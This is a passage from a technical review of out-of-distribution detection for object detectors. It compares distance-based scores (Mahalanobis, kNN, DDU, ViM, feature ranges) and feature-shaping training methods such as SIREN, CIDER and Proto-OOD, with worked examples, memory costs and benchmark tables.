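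The score works best if each class's features form a single elliptical cloud of about the same shape as the others. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that deep features may not meet these conditions. The shared covariance, S, also mainly reflects the most common classes. In a driving dataset full of cars, S could be too small in the directions in which pedestrians' features vary, which would make ordinary pedestrians appear out-of-distribution.

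### When a class splits in two

Suppose a detector's "bus" features form two tight clusters of equal size, with buses seen from the front near (3, 0) and buses seen from the side near (−3, 0). The class mean is the origin, where there are no buses. The variance of the first feature is about 9, so the centre of each cluster has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1 from the mean. An unknown object at the origin has a distance of 0, which is lower than a typical bus's, so any threshold that accepts the buses will accept the object too.

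The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score avoids this by keeping the training vectors instead of summarizing them. It sorts them by their Euclidean distance from the new vector and uses the k-th closest, z_(k):

kNN score = −‖z − z_(k)‖

The origin is about 3 from its nearest neighbours, while a bus in either cluster has many others close by, so kNN correctly ranks the origin as more likely to be out-of-distribution. kNN doesn't assume that the features form a particular shape, but it needs enough training vectors near every kind of known object.

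It can also rank the points in the earlier example correctly without estimating a covariance. If 1,000 training vectors followed that Gaussian, there would be about 50 per unit of area around (3, 0) and about one per 20 units of area around (0, 2).

The choice of k matters most for rare objects. If each bus cluster had only 20 members and k were 30, a bus's 30th neighbour would be in the other cluster, 6 away, while the origin's would still be 3 away, so the unknown object would again look more familiar than the bus. But with k = 1, a single mislabelled statue in the training set would make similar statues look familiar.

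Euclidean distance gives every feature equal weight, so in high dimensions random variation can hide a difference in a few features. Suppose an unknown object differs from known ones by 1 in a single feature, while the other 2,047 features vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The random variation alone puts two known objects at a squared distance of about 41, and the informative feature adds only 1. Lee and colleagues argue that distances in general dilute evidence found in only a few directions.

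Another way to deal with irregular features is to train the network so that each class forms one compact cluster.

### Densities and leftover directions

DDU, short for "deep deterministic uncertainty", fits a Gaussian to each class and measures how dense the training features are around the new vector:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, S_c)

Here π_c is the share of training detections in class c, and N is the Gaussian density with that class's mean and covariance. If all classes share one covariance, the log density is a constant plus log Σ_c π_c·exp(−d_c²/2), where d_c is the Mahalanobis distance to class c. The nearest class usually contributes most of the sum, so the density ranks detections in nearly the same order as the Mahalanobis score.

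Separate covariances let each class have its own shape, but they also lower the density of widely spread classes. Suppose features have 256 dimensions and the standard deviation for pedestrians is twice that for buses in every dimension. At the same Mahalanobis distance, a pedestrian's log density is lower by 256 × log 2, or about 177. A typical member of either class has a squared distance of about 256, but a vector near the bus class would need a squared distance of about 611 to have a density as low as a typical pedestrian's. A threshold low enough to accept most pedestrians would therefore also accept vectors much farther from the bus mean than a typical bus is. DDU also fails on the split bus class, because a single Gaussian for that class has its highest density at the origin.

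ViM, or virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It first shifts the feature vectors so that the constant terms of the final layer drop out, then finds the D directions in which the training features vary most. The rest of the vector, r, lies in directions that training objects hardly use. ViM converts the length of r into an extra "virtual" logit and subtracts the energy score:

ViM = α‖r‖ − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

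Here z_j is a logit. A higher result means a less familiar object, so the OOD score is −ViM. The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale. It is the average top logit of a sample of training detections divided by their average ‖r‖.

For example, if those averages are 10 and 5, α is 2. A car with ‖r‖ = 5 and an energy score of 10 gets a ViM score of 0, and a horse with ‖r‖ = 8 and an energy score of 11 gets 5. Energy alone would rank the horse as more familiar than the car, but including the leftover part of the features reverses the order.

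ViM depends on energy to catch objects that are unusual only within the D main directions, because differences there don't change r. D and α also need care on detection transformers. The recommended D is 1,000 for vectors longer than 1,000 numbers and 512 otherwise, according to Montoya and colleagues, but a vector of 256 numbers needs a smaller D to have any leftover directions. A sigmoid confidence of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of zero, and if the average top logit is near zero, α will be too, so the features will barely affect the score.

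### Covariances in thousands of dimensions

For 2,048 features, a covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. If there are fewer training detections than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Even with more detections, the estimated variance tends to be too low in the directions of least variance, which the inverse weights most heavily. If the true variance in one direction is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, that direction contributes ten times as much as it should to the squared distance.

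Lee and colleagues reduce this problem with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

S′ = (1 − ρ)S + ρ·m·I

Here m is the average variance over all features and I is the identity matrix. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, comes from a formula that makes it larger when the estimate of S is noisier. With the earlier variances of 4 and 0.25 and a ρ of 0.1, the new variances are 3.81 and 0.44. The distance of (3, 0) is still about 1.5, but the distance of (0, 2) falls from 4 to 3.0. With ρ = 1, the ranking would be the same as with Euclidean distance.

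### Scaling features to length one

The published kNN method divides each feature vector by its length before comparing it with others, so the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), by Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein, also divides each vector by its length before computing Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues adopt this step because it improves Mahalanobis-based scores.

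Scaling vectors to the same length helps when known objects of the same class have vectors that point in similar directions but differ in length. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (20, 2) are far apart but become identical after scaling. But an unknown object at (2, 0.2) becomes identical to them too. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe this trade-off for their own method, which scaling makes less sensitive to changes that mainly affect a vector's length.

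In the two-cluster example, scaling can help Mahalanobis distance. Scaled vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, so none can land on the class mean at the origin. An unknown object at (0, 0.1) moves to (0, 1), where its Mahalanobis distance is large because the second feature barely varies among buses. But if the class had four equal clusters, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each feature would have a variance of about 0.5. Every point on the circle would then have a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.41, so the score couldn't be used to separate objects in the gaps from those in the clusters, though kNN still could.

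### Boxes of different sizes

The distance also depends on the size of the box. A small airplane can be farther from its class mean than a large unknown object is, because small boxes give different features. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with equal numbers of small and large boxes. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, on a scale that allows negative values, and unknown objects are 2 farther out in each group. The AUROC is 92% within each group but 71% when all boxes are ranked together, because every large unknown object has a smaller distance than nearly every small known one.

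Their own score, PLUM (for "Pooled, Leveled, Unit-norm Mahalanobis"), divides boxes into eight groups, using four size levels and whether the box touches the edge of the image. It corrects for the remaining effect of size within each group, then ranks a new box against n known reference boxes from the same group:

rank = (1 + number of reference boxes with the same or a lower score) / (n + 1)

A rank below 0.05 flags the object as unknown. In the paper's example, a giraffe that the detector called a horse with 0.96 confidence had a rank of 0.002, while a real horse had a rank of 0.92. If new known boxes were statistically interchangeable with the reference boxes, this rule would wrongly flag at most 5% of known objects in every group. On PASCAL-VOC, the actual rates ranged from 0.8% to 7.5%, compared with 0.05% to 20.1% for a single ranking.

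### Which layer to use

YOLOv8 has no ready-made feature vector for each object, so Montoya and colleagues used RoIAlign to extract features from a convolutional layer. RoIAlign places a fixed grid, here 9 × 9, over the predicted box and interpolates feature values in each cell. Averaging over the cells gives one number per channel (the output of one learned filter). They chose the last backbone layer after evaluating each one. Choosing a layer by its results on OOD data carries the same risk as tuning ODIN's step size that way.

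Averaging also discards information. A channel with the values (0, 0, 0, 8) has the same average as one with (2, 2, 2, 2). To test whether this matters, Hassan and colleagues capped large values, summed each channel's average, spread or peak over all channels, and multiplied the energy score by that sum. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using the peak instead of the average lowered the FPR95 from 24.9% to 16.6%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the average did slightly better, at 28.4% against 29.9% for the peak. So averaging sometimes discards useful information, at least for image classifiers.

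Layer depth may matter more. Lee and colleagues computed the same distance at different layers of a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC. The table gives AUROC averaged over two sets of OOD images.

| Layer, from early to late | One ranking for all boxes | Ranking within size and edge groups |
|---|---|---|
| First backbone stage tested | 72.5% | 86.8% |
| Last backbone stage | 74.2% | 93.0% |
| Feature pyramid (combines several resolutions) | 53.9% | 82.3% |
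| First fully connected layer | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| Second fully connected layer | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| Logits | 78.0% | 76.9% |

The usual feature vector, from the second fully connected layer, performed poorly with either ranking. Lee and colleagues explain that the later layers serve only to separate the known classes, so they need not preserve what distinguishes an unknown object. Very early layers describe local patterns more than objects. With one ranking for all boxes, the logits outperformed the last backbone stage, so a comparison of layers can depend on how the score treats box size.

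Adding features from earlier layers can improve detection of very different images but worsen it for images of similar classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 image classifier, adding convolutional features from four layers to the final feature vector. This raised AUROC from 83.5% to 89.9% on very different images but lowered it from 79.6% to 76.2% on similar classes. Similar classes share many textures and edges, so early features add little there. PLUM failed in a related way when it accepted a zebra that the detector had labelled a horse.

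### Scores based on ranges

Another approach records the range of each feature in the training data and tests whether a new object's features fall within those ranges. The ranges form a box in feature space, which is unrelated to the bounding box around an object in the image. The original version, from 2020, splits each class into clusters and records the minimum and maximum of every feature in each cluster. It accepts a new object if its features fall inside any box belonging to the predicted class.

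Yahiaoui and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with two graded scores. One counts the features that are out of range, and the other adds up how far out of range they are. Each score is calculated for every cluster, and the smallest value is used. For the split bus class, the first feature might range from 2.8 to 3.2 in one cluster and from −3.2 to −2.8 in the other, while the second feature ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 in both. The origin then has one feature out of range, by 2.8, and the buses have none. The scores can only tell the origin from the buses if the clustering step separates front views from side views, because a single box around both clusters would contain the origin.

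Ranges also ignore correlations. If two features always rise together, from (0, 0) to (10, 10), a single box accepts (10, 0) even though no known object is near it. Mahalanobis distance would reject that point. One mislabelled training detection can also stretch a range by changing its minimum or maximum.

A further variant weights each class's result by the classifier's probability for that class, so it depends on the outputs as well as the features. It helped most on ImageNet, which has many classes to confuse. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and very different images, the sum of out-of-range distances reached an AUROC of 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for kNN and 89.7% for Mahalanobis distance. For a CIFAR-100 classifier and similar classes, the sum reached 77.3% and kNN reached 80.2%. These results come from image classifiers, so they don't include the errors of framing and size that detector boxes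 add.

### Memory and computing costs

All these scores reuse features that the detector has already computed, so they need no second forward pass. They differ widely in what they store and search. The estimates below are for 20 classes with 5,000 training detections each, 2,048 features and four bytes per number. They exclude the resources needed to crop features from an earlier layer.

| Score | Main data stored | Memory | Operations per new box |
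|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | class means, one covariance | 17 MB | 4 million |
| DDU, separate covariances | class means, 20 covariances | 336 MB | 84 million |
| ViM, D = 1,000 | 1,048 leftover directions | 9 MB | 2 million |
| kNN, exact search | all 100,000 vectors | 819 MB | 205 million |
| Feature ranges | 70 boxes per class | 23 MB | 0.3 million |

The number of boxes per class is the square root of the number of training examples in that class, following Yahiaoui and colleagues. Monitoring more layers would add overhead.

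kNN is the only one of these whose memory grows in direct proportion to the training set. The BDD100K validation images alone gave Lee and colleagues 206,339 detections of known objects, and storing 2,048 features for each would take 1.7 GB. An exact search would also cost about 420 million operations per box, repeated for every object in the image. Engineers can store a random sample or use an approximate search index, but both may miss the few neighbours of a rare known object. Shorter vectors help more directly. With the 256 features common in detection transformers, the 100,000 vectors in the table would take 102 MB, and each search would need 26 million operations.

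Feature ranges are simple to update with new training data, because they only need widening where a new value falls outside them. Mahalanobis distance needs new means and a new inverse covariance, which engineers can compute from running totals without keeping the old vectors. Adding a vector for kNN is easy in principle, but Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that the search index typically needs maintenance as the stored set changes. Removing a mislabelled detection is easiest with kNN, because deleting its vector is enough. If that detection widened a feature range, engineers need the other training values to narrow it again.

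## Can training make these distances more reliable?

The distance scores described so far use the features that ordinary training produces. Engineers can also change the training so that the features of each class's objects end up close together and a simple distance is enough to detect out-of-distribution objects.

Du, Gozum and colleagues (2022) did this for object detectors in *SIREN*. They plotted the feature vectors of an ordinary Deformable DETR trained on PASCAL-VOC and saw irregular shapes, unlike the Gaussian clouds that Mahalanobis distance assumes. Their method adds a small branch to the detector and a training loss term that draws each class's vectors together.

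### How SIREN trains a detector

SIREN keeps the detector's usual class and box outputs. For each training object, the added branch works as follows:

1. Take the object's feature vector, which has 256 numbers in Deformable DETR.
2. Pass it through a projection head, a two-layer network that outputs a shorter vector. Du and colleagues used 16 numbers for PASCAL-VOC and 64 for BDD100K.
3. Divide the short vector by its length. The result, r, has length one, so it lies on the surface of a sphere.
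4. Move the prototype of the object's class slightly towards r. The prototype μ_c is a unit vector that represents the average direction of class c, and the update is μ_c ← normalize(0.95·μ_c + 0.05·r).
5. Compute a loss that is low when r points towards its own class's prototype more than towards the others. Multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the usual detection loss.

Step 4 is an exponential moving average. An object's influence on the prototype halves after about 14 more objects of the same class, so the prototype keeps up with a network that is still changing. Recomputing the class means from all the training objects would repeatedly interrupt training.

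The added loss also changes the rest of the detector, because training adjusts the whole network to reduce it. After training, the detector still classifies objects with its ordinary class outputs, and only the OOD score uses r.

### The von Mises-Fisher distribution

The loss in step 5 assumes that each class's vectors follow a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, which has the density

p(r; μ, κ) = Z_d(κ) · exp(κ μᵀr)

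Both vectors have length one, so μᵀr is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The density is highest at the mean direction μ and falls as the angle grows. The concentration κ, which is zero or more, controls how quickly it falls, and κ = 0 spreads the vectors evenly over the sphere. The factor Z_d(κ) makes the total probability equal to one in d dimensions:

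Z_d(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / ((2π)^(d/2) · I_(d/2−1)(κ))

Here I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, which standard software can compute.

The same κ gives a looser cluster in more dimensions. With κ = 10, the average cosine between a vector drawn from the distribution and the mean direction is 0.90 in three dimensions, 0.49 in 16 and 0.15 in 64. The cosine falls because a high-dimensional sphere has far more surface at wide angles from any given direction than close to it.

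*Directional Statistics-based Deep Metric Learning for Image Classification and Retrieval* (2018) had already used this distribution to train image networks. The distribution suits SIREN mainly because a single number describes the spread of a class, so there is no covariance matrix to estimate. However, every cluster has to be round, since the density depends only on the angle to the mean. Scaling features to unit length can also help with rare classes. *MARVEL* (2026), which applies the vMF distribution to image classification with very unequal class sizes, notes that the length of a feature vector often reflects how common its class is, which can bias a classifier towards common classes.

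SIREN gives each class its own concentration, κ_c. All of them start at 10, and training adjusts them along with the network's weights. The probability of class c is then

p(c | r) = Z_d(κ_c)·exp(κ_c μ_cᵀr) / Σ_j Z_d(κ_j)·exp(κ_j μ_jᵀr)

and the loss is −log of the correct class's probability, averaged over the training objects.

### Why the score uses density

Du and colleagues tested two OOD scores on the projected vectors. One is the ordinary kNN score, with k = 10. The other, the vMF score, is the density at the best-fitting class:

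vMF score = max_c Z_d(κ_c) · exp(κ_c μ_cᵀr)

The class probability would have been a poor choice. Suppose a detector has two classes, car and truck, each with a concentration of 10, and it labels two objects "car".

| Object | Cosine to car prototype | Cosine to truck prototype | Probability of "car" | Density for "car", divided by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9975 | exp(9) ≈ 8,103 |
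| Hay bale | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9975 | exp(3) ≈ 20 |

The hay bale and the car are both more similar to the "car" prototype than to the "truck" prototype, by a cosine gap of 0.6. Their class probabilities are therefore the same, through the cancellation that also affects softmax. But the hay bale's vector is about 73° from the car prototype and the car's is only 26° away, so the density is about 400 times higher for the car.

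A summary table in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) lists SIREN's score as the highest class probability, but Du and colleagues' formula for the score is the density.

If all classes have the same concentration κ, the vMF score ranks objects by their largest cosine to any class prototype. If concentrations differ, a single threshold may not suit every class, a problem DDU also has with separate covariances. In 16 dimensions, a typical member of a class with κ = 5 has a density about 70 times lower than a typical member of a class with κ = 20. A threshold low enough to accept the κ = 5 member would also accept vectors with a cosine of only 0.47 to the κ = 20 class's prototype, although members of that class average 0.69.

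Burapacheep and Li add up the densities of all the classes instead of taking the largest. If the classes are equally common and share one concentration κ, the log of this sum is the energy score of the logits κμ_cᵀr, apart from a constant. If the features also follow von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distributions, the energy score has a density interpretation, which it lacks with ordinary logits.

### What makes the clusters compact?

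SIREN's loss depends only on the class probability, so it doesn't directly reward high density. A training car in the hay bale's position would have a loss of 0.0025, the same as one close to the car prototype. Burapacheep and Li argue that training still raises the density of known objects, because each step raises the cosine to the correct prototype and lowers the cosines to the others. Each step does move in that direction, but its size is proportional to one minus the correct class's probability. At a probability of 0.9975, the step is 0.25% of its full size.

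The clusters can become compact anyway, partly because the prototypes move. Suppose the car and truck prototypes are perpendicular. The loss for a car is then lowest 45° beyond the car prototype, on the side away from trucks. As cars move there, their prototype follows, and the truck prototype likewise moves away from cars. This continues until the two prototypes are opposite each other, where the loss for a car is lowest at its own prototype.

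Adding classes makes it harder for a vector to get a high class probability without being close to its own prototype. With two classes, the hay bale got a high probability of "car" because it pointed away from trucks. With 20 classes, no vector can point strongly away from all 19 other prototypes if they are spread around the sphere. If the 20 prototypes sum to zero and κ = 10, a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to its own prototype can have a class probability of at most 0.55. At a cosine of 0.9, the probability can exceed 0.99. The loss therefore favours dense clusters as long as the prototypes are well spread.

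Learning κ can work against this, because a high κ, which describes a tight cluster in the vMF model, also reduces the loss's pressure to form one. If both concentrations in the two-class example rose from 10 to 40, the loss at the hay bale's position would be practically zero, so training would do almost nothing to move a car there closer.

SIREN trains only on known classes, so its loss cannot prevent the vector of an unknown object, such as a zebra, from landing near the horse prototype. Compact clusters leave more empty space on the sphere, but whether unknown objects fall into that space depends on the features that reach the projection head.

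### kNN does better on the same vectors

The kNN score outperformed the vMF score in every test Du and colleagues ran, even though both used the same projected vectors. The table gives AUROC with COCO and OpenImages as OOD data.

| Detector and training data | vMF score (COCO / OpenImages) | kNN score (COCO / OpenImages) |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, PASCAL-VOC | 76.1% / 71.1% | 78.2% / 74.9% |
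| Deformable DETR, BDD100K | 80.1% / 79.8% | 86.6% / 89.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | 85.4% / 82.8% | 89.7% / 88.8% |

If each class formed a vMF cluster with the learned concentration, kNN would give a noisy estimate of a density that the vMF score computes directly, so it should have no advantage. Its lead suggests that the clusters have some other shape, or that the learned concentrations don't match their spread.

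Du and colleagues tested the concentrations by estimating them from the finished vectors instead. If ‖r̄‖ is the length of the average vector in a class, then

κ ≈ ‖r̄‖(d − ‖r̄‖²) / (1 − ‖r̄‖²)

The average vector is nearly as long as the individual vectors if they all point the same way, and close to zero if they cancel out. Estimating the concentration from this length lowered the vMF score's AUROC from 76.1% to 73.0% on COCO and from 71.1% to 70.3% on OpenImages. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to the imprecision of the approximation. This seems unlikely, because in 16 dimensions the formula is accurate to about 1% for concentrations of 10 and 20. More likely, the clusters are stretched or split, so no single concentration can describe them.

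### Which of SIREN's settings matter?

Du and colleagues varied SIREN's settings one at a time on Deformable DETR, with PASCAL-VOC as the known data and COCO as the OOD data. These results use the kNN score.

| Setting | Values | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed concentration | 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 74.9, 77.3, 77.7, 76.2, 76.5 |
| Learned concentration | starts at 10 | 78.2 |
| Weight of the added loss | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 76.0, 77.0, 77.3, 78.2, 78.2, 75.9 |
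| Dimensions | 8, 16, 32, 64, 80 | 77.7, 78.2, 77.9, 76.9, 76.8 |
| Neighbours, k | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 | 77.5, 78.1, 78.2, 78.0, 77.9, 77.6, 77.4 |
| Projection head | linear, nonlinear | 78.0, 78.2 |

Most of these effects are small. Learned concentrations scored 78.23%, compared with 77.67% for the best fixed value. The 0.56-point gain exceeds the standard deviation of 0.2 over three training runs, but it is hardly enough on its own to justify learning the concentrations. The choice of k changes AUROC by less than a point. Eight dimensions did better here than 64 or 80, although Du and colleagues say that eight lose considerable information.

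The nonlinear projection head helps the vMF score more than it helps kNN. On COCO, the vMF score's AUROC rose from 71.7% with a linear head to 76.1% with a nonlinear one, while kNN's rose by 0.2 points. On OpenImages, kNN gained 2.5 points. This makes sense if the nonlinear layer helps produce rounder clusters, since kNN doesn't need them.

Adding the loss at all had a much larger effect than any of these choices. Even with a weight of 0.1, AUROC was 76.0%, compared with 62.2% for kNN on an ordinary Deformable DETR.

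That gain may not carry over to other training data. On BDD100K with COCO as the OOD data, Du and colleagues reported a rise from 80.9% to 86.6%. When Lee and colleagues re-ran the published SIREN detector, its kNN score reached a similar 86.1%, but plain kNN reached 87.6%. For both methods, they used the value of k and the set of stored vectors that worked best on each OOD set. So on driving scenes, choosing k and the stored vectors well may improve plain kNN as much as retraining does.

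### Pushing the classes apart

SIREN spreads its prototypes only as a side effect of separating the classes. CIDER, a related method for image classifiers, does it directly. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, combine two losses. The compactness loss is SIREN's loss with one fixed concentration for all classes, which they set to 10. The dispersion loss is high when prototypes are close together:

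dispersion loss = (1/C) Σ_i log[ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(10·μ_iᵀμ_j) ]

Here C is the number of classes. Ming and colleagues explain the idea with a classifier trained on cats and dogs that is given an image of a fox. The fox's vector tends to fall between the two prototypes. If the prototypes are 60° apart, a vector halfway between them is only 30° from each, but if they are 90° apart, it is 45° from each and easier to flag.

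These angles were measured on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much farther OOD images were from their nearest prototype than known images were, averaged over five OOD datasets. Supervised contrastive loss, in the second row, pulls images of the same class together without using prototypes.

| Training loss | Angle between prototypes | Angle from image to own prototype | Extra angle for OOD images |
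|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

Compared with ordinary training, CIDER made the clusters only about 3° tighter but moved the prototypes 20° further apart. The extra angle for OOD images more than tripled, so spreading the classes apart apparently helped more than tightening them.

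On CIFAR-100, adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%, but the effect varied widely between OOD datasets. AUROC rose from 85.8% to 96.3% on LSUN and fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on Places365, although both are sets of scene images. The dispersion loss worked poorly alone, with an AUROC of 54.1% and a classification accuracy of 2%, because nothing tied the images to their prototypes.

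With CIDER's features, Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 than kNN (44.4% compared with 46.9%). Its FPR95 had been higher than kNN's with supervised contrastive training (67.2% compared with 60.2%). A score that summarizes each class can therefore match kNN if training makes the clusters regular enough. Unlike the vMF score, Mahalanobis distance allows for stretched clusters.

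Ming and colleagues point out that SIREN lacks a dispersion loss, but they tested theirs only on whole images.

### Proto-OOD learns the comparison

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proto-OOD* that training on known objects alone isn't enough to separate unknown ones. Their detector is RT-DETR, and they also train a network to compare objects with prototypes, using artificial outliers as negative examples.

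Proto-OOD first trains a projection head with a contrastive loss, which pulls objects of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. On PASCAL-VOC, it starts collecting class prototypes after 40 epochs (passes through the training data), once the features represent the classes well enough. Five epochs later, it starts training a similarity module, a two-layer network that takes an object's vector and a class prototype and outputs a similarity s between 0 and 1. At test time, the score is s multiplied by exp(cosine similarity).

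The method creates an outlier by taking a real object's vector and adding a weighted average of all the prototypes, with more weight on the classes least like the object. The published settings make the weights nearly equal, so if 20 prototypes were spread perfectly evenly, they would almost cancel out, and the outlier would be the original vector shortened by about 2%. Real prototypes are presumably less balanced, but the outliers differ less from known objects as the contrastive loss spreads the prototypes more evenly.

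The contrastive loss and the outlier generator each helped slightly. On PASCAL-VOC with COCO as OOD data, a version that had neither and used background regions as negative examples had an AUROC of 87.9%. Adding the contrastive loss raised this to 89.1%, and then adding the generated outliers raised it to 90.2%. FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 31.8% and then 31.0%. In the OpenImages results, AUROC rose from 86.4% to 88.0% and then 89.7%.

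The comparison with SIREN is less clear than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues changed the test so that it counts only the K most confident detections in each image of known objects, where K is the number of labelled objects in that image. This excludes many false detections that would otherwise count as known. Their main table compares Proto-OOD under the new rule with SIREN under the old one, giving AUROCs on COCO of 90.2% for Proto-OOD and 76.1% for SIREN. When they tested SIREN's vMF score under the new rule, its AUROC was 91.0%, slightly higher than Proto-OOD's.

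Proto-OOD still did better than SIREN on the other measures under the new rule. Its FPR95 on COCO was 31.0%, compared with 44.6% for SIREN, and its AUROC on OpenImages was 89.7%, compared with 85.4%. But SIREN used Deformable DETR, so some of these differences may come from the detector. The change of rule alone shifted SIREN's AUROC on COCO by almost 15 points, a far larger effect than either part of Proto-OOD had.

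### Later work on shaping features

Research from 2025 and 2026 has extended the idea in several directions, including outside object detection. In *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zou and colleagues (2025) place the prototypes as far apart as possible before training, then draw the images towards them. This prevents training from settling on a poor arrangement. They report a 5.37% reduction in FPR95 on CIFAR-100 compared with the best earlier methods.

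*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) applies class prototypes to individual points from a laser scanner rather than to boxes. One loss aligns each class's average feature vector with its prototype from the previous epoch and pushes it away from other classes. A second loss pushes the vectors of known points away from the origin, so vector length can help indicate how familiar a point is. SIREN, by contrast, discards vector length.

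A broader comparison gives less reason to expect prototypes to improve detection in general. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares ResNet-18 classifiers trained with four kinds of loss, with five runs per loss on each dataset. Ordinary classification loss gave the most consistent OOD results overall, although other losses were competitive in some settings.

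However, Genç and colleagues converted the distances from their prototype-trained networks into class probabilities and used the highest probability or the entropy as the OOD score. This discards the overall distance, just as the class probability did for the hay bale. They describe their results as comparisons between combinations of a loss and a score, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from prototype training combined with a density or kNN score.

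### What it costs

SIREN adds little training time if a detector is trained with it from the start. According to the appendix to *SIREN*, training Deformable DETR on eight GPUs took 10.1 hours instead of 9.7 on PASCAL-VOC, and 27.7 instead of 27 on BDD100K. But a detector already in use would have to be retrained, which adding a post-hoc score doesn't require. Retraining also changes the detector, so engineers would have to repeat their tests of its ordinary detections.

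With the chosen settings, SIREN didn't reduce accuracy on known objects. Deformable DETR's mAP was 60.8% with SIREN and 60.6% without it on PASCAL-VOC, and 31.3% in both cases on BDD100K. Other settings did reduce accuracy, with mAP falling to 56.0% when the weight of the added loss was increased from 1.5 to 2.5, and to 58.1% when 32 dimensions were used instead of 16. For Proto-OOD, Chen and colleagues report an mAP of 65.4% on PASCAL-VOC, but their tables don't include an ordinary RT-DETR for comparison.

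Developers also have to choose the training settings without knowing which unknown objects the detector will encounter. Du and colleagues used PASCAL-VOC images with added speckle noise as stand-in OOD data. This avoids tuning on the test data, but the noisy images are degraded views of known objects rather than images of new ones. AUROC on these images also varied erratically with the loss weight (73.2% at 0.1, 70.5% at 1.0 and 73.5% at 1.5), so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

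Shorter vectors reduce the memory the finished system needs. Storing 100,000 vectors of 16 numbers for kNN takes 6.4 MB, compared with 102 MB for the original 256 numbers. The vMF score needs only 20 prototypes and 20 concentrations, or 340 numbers. These savings matter less if a post-hoc score works better. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Deformable DETR, PLUM's post-hoc distances on earlier backbone features had a higher AUROC than SIREN's kNN score on all four pairs of datasets.

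## Which scores did better on the standard benchmark?

Most published comparisons of these scores use the benchmark that VOS introduced in 2022. With a detector trained on everyday photographs, kNN distance did slightly better than energy, but the difference mostly disappeared in a later rerun. Mahalanobis distance did about as well as guessing. With a detector trained on driving scenes, both distances had a much higher AUROC than energy. The strongest results since then come from methods that use features from earlier layers or add a second, larger model.

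### What the benchmark compares

The benchmark has two versions, one for detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC and one for detectors trained on BDD100K. In both, the known objects come from held-out images of the training dataset, and the OOD objects come from COCO and OpenImages photographs that contain no class the detector knows. This leaves 930 COCO images for the VOC detector, according to *Dream-Box* (2025).

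As Lee and colleagues state, every detection on an image from the training dataset counts as known, and every detection on an OOD image counts as OOD. If the VOC detector draws a box around a zebra in a COCO photograph, the detection is OOD, and so is a box around a bare patch of grass. With this rule, nobody has to label the boxes, but some detections get the wrong label.

The benchmark compares scores only on boxes above a confidence threshold, set where F1 is highest on known validation images. For Lee and colleagues' Faster R-CNN, the threshold was 0.57 on PASCAL-VOC and 0.40 on BDD100K. This filtering puts MSP at a disadvantage. Their detector produced the following numbers of detections.

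| Training dataset | Known detections | OOD detections, COCO | OOD detections, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 17,155 | 1,216 | 2,171 |
| BDD100K | 206,339 | 2,382 | 1,312 |

The OOD sets are small enough for chance to affect the results. If half of the 1,216 COCO detections are wrongly accepted as in-distribution, the standard error of FPR95 is about 1.4 percentage points, and it is larger if errors tend to occur together in the same photograph. A gap of a point or two between separately trained detectors is therefore weak evidence that one score is better.

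### The 2022 results

Du and colleagues published the comparison below in their SIREN paper. Every row uses Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC. The figures are percentages, with COCO first and OpenImages second.

| Score | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | output | 83.45 / 81.91 | 70.99 / 73.13 |
| Energy | output | 83.69 / 82.98 | 56.89 / 58.69 |
| Mahalanobis | distance | 59.25 / 57.42 | 96.46 / 96.27 |
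| kNN | distance | 87.14 / 84.54 | 52.67 / 53.67 |
| VOS | output, retrained | 88.70 / 85.23 | 47.53 / 51.33 |
| SIREN-vMF | distance, retrained | 85.36 / 82.78 | 64.68 / 68.53 |
| SIREN-kNN | distance, retrained | 89.67 / 88.80 | 47.45 / 50.38 |

The best and worst performing scores are both distance-based, so you can't predict much about how well a score will work from its category. Mahalanobis distance accepted 96% of OOD detections at the FPR95 threshold, slightly more than the 95% a random score would accept.

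The energy score's FPR95 was 14 points lower than MSP's on both OOD sets, but its AUROC was only 0.2 and 1.1 points higher.

SIREN-kNN differs from energy in both its score and its features, which retraining has reshaped. The plain kNN row lets us separate the two effects.

| Change | AUROC gain | FPR95 reduction |
|---|---|---|
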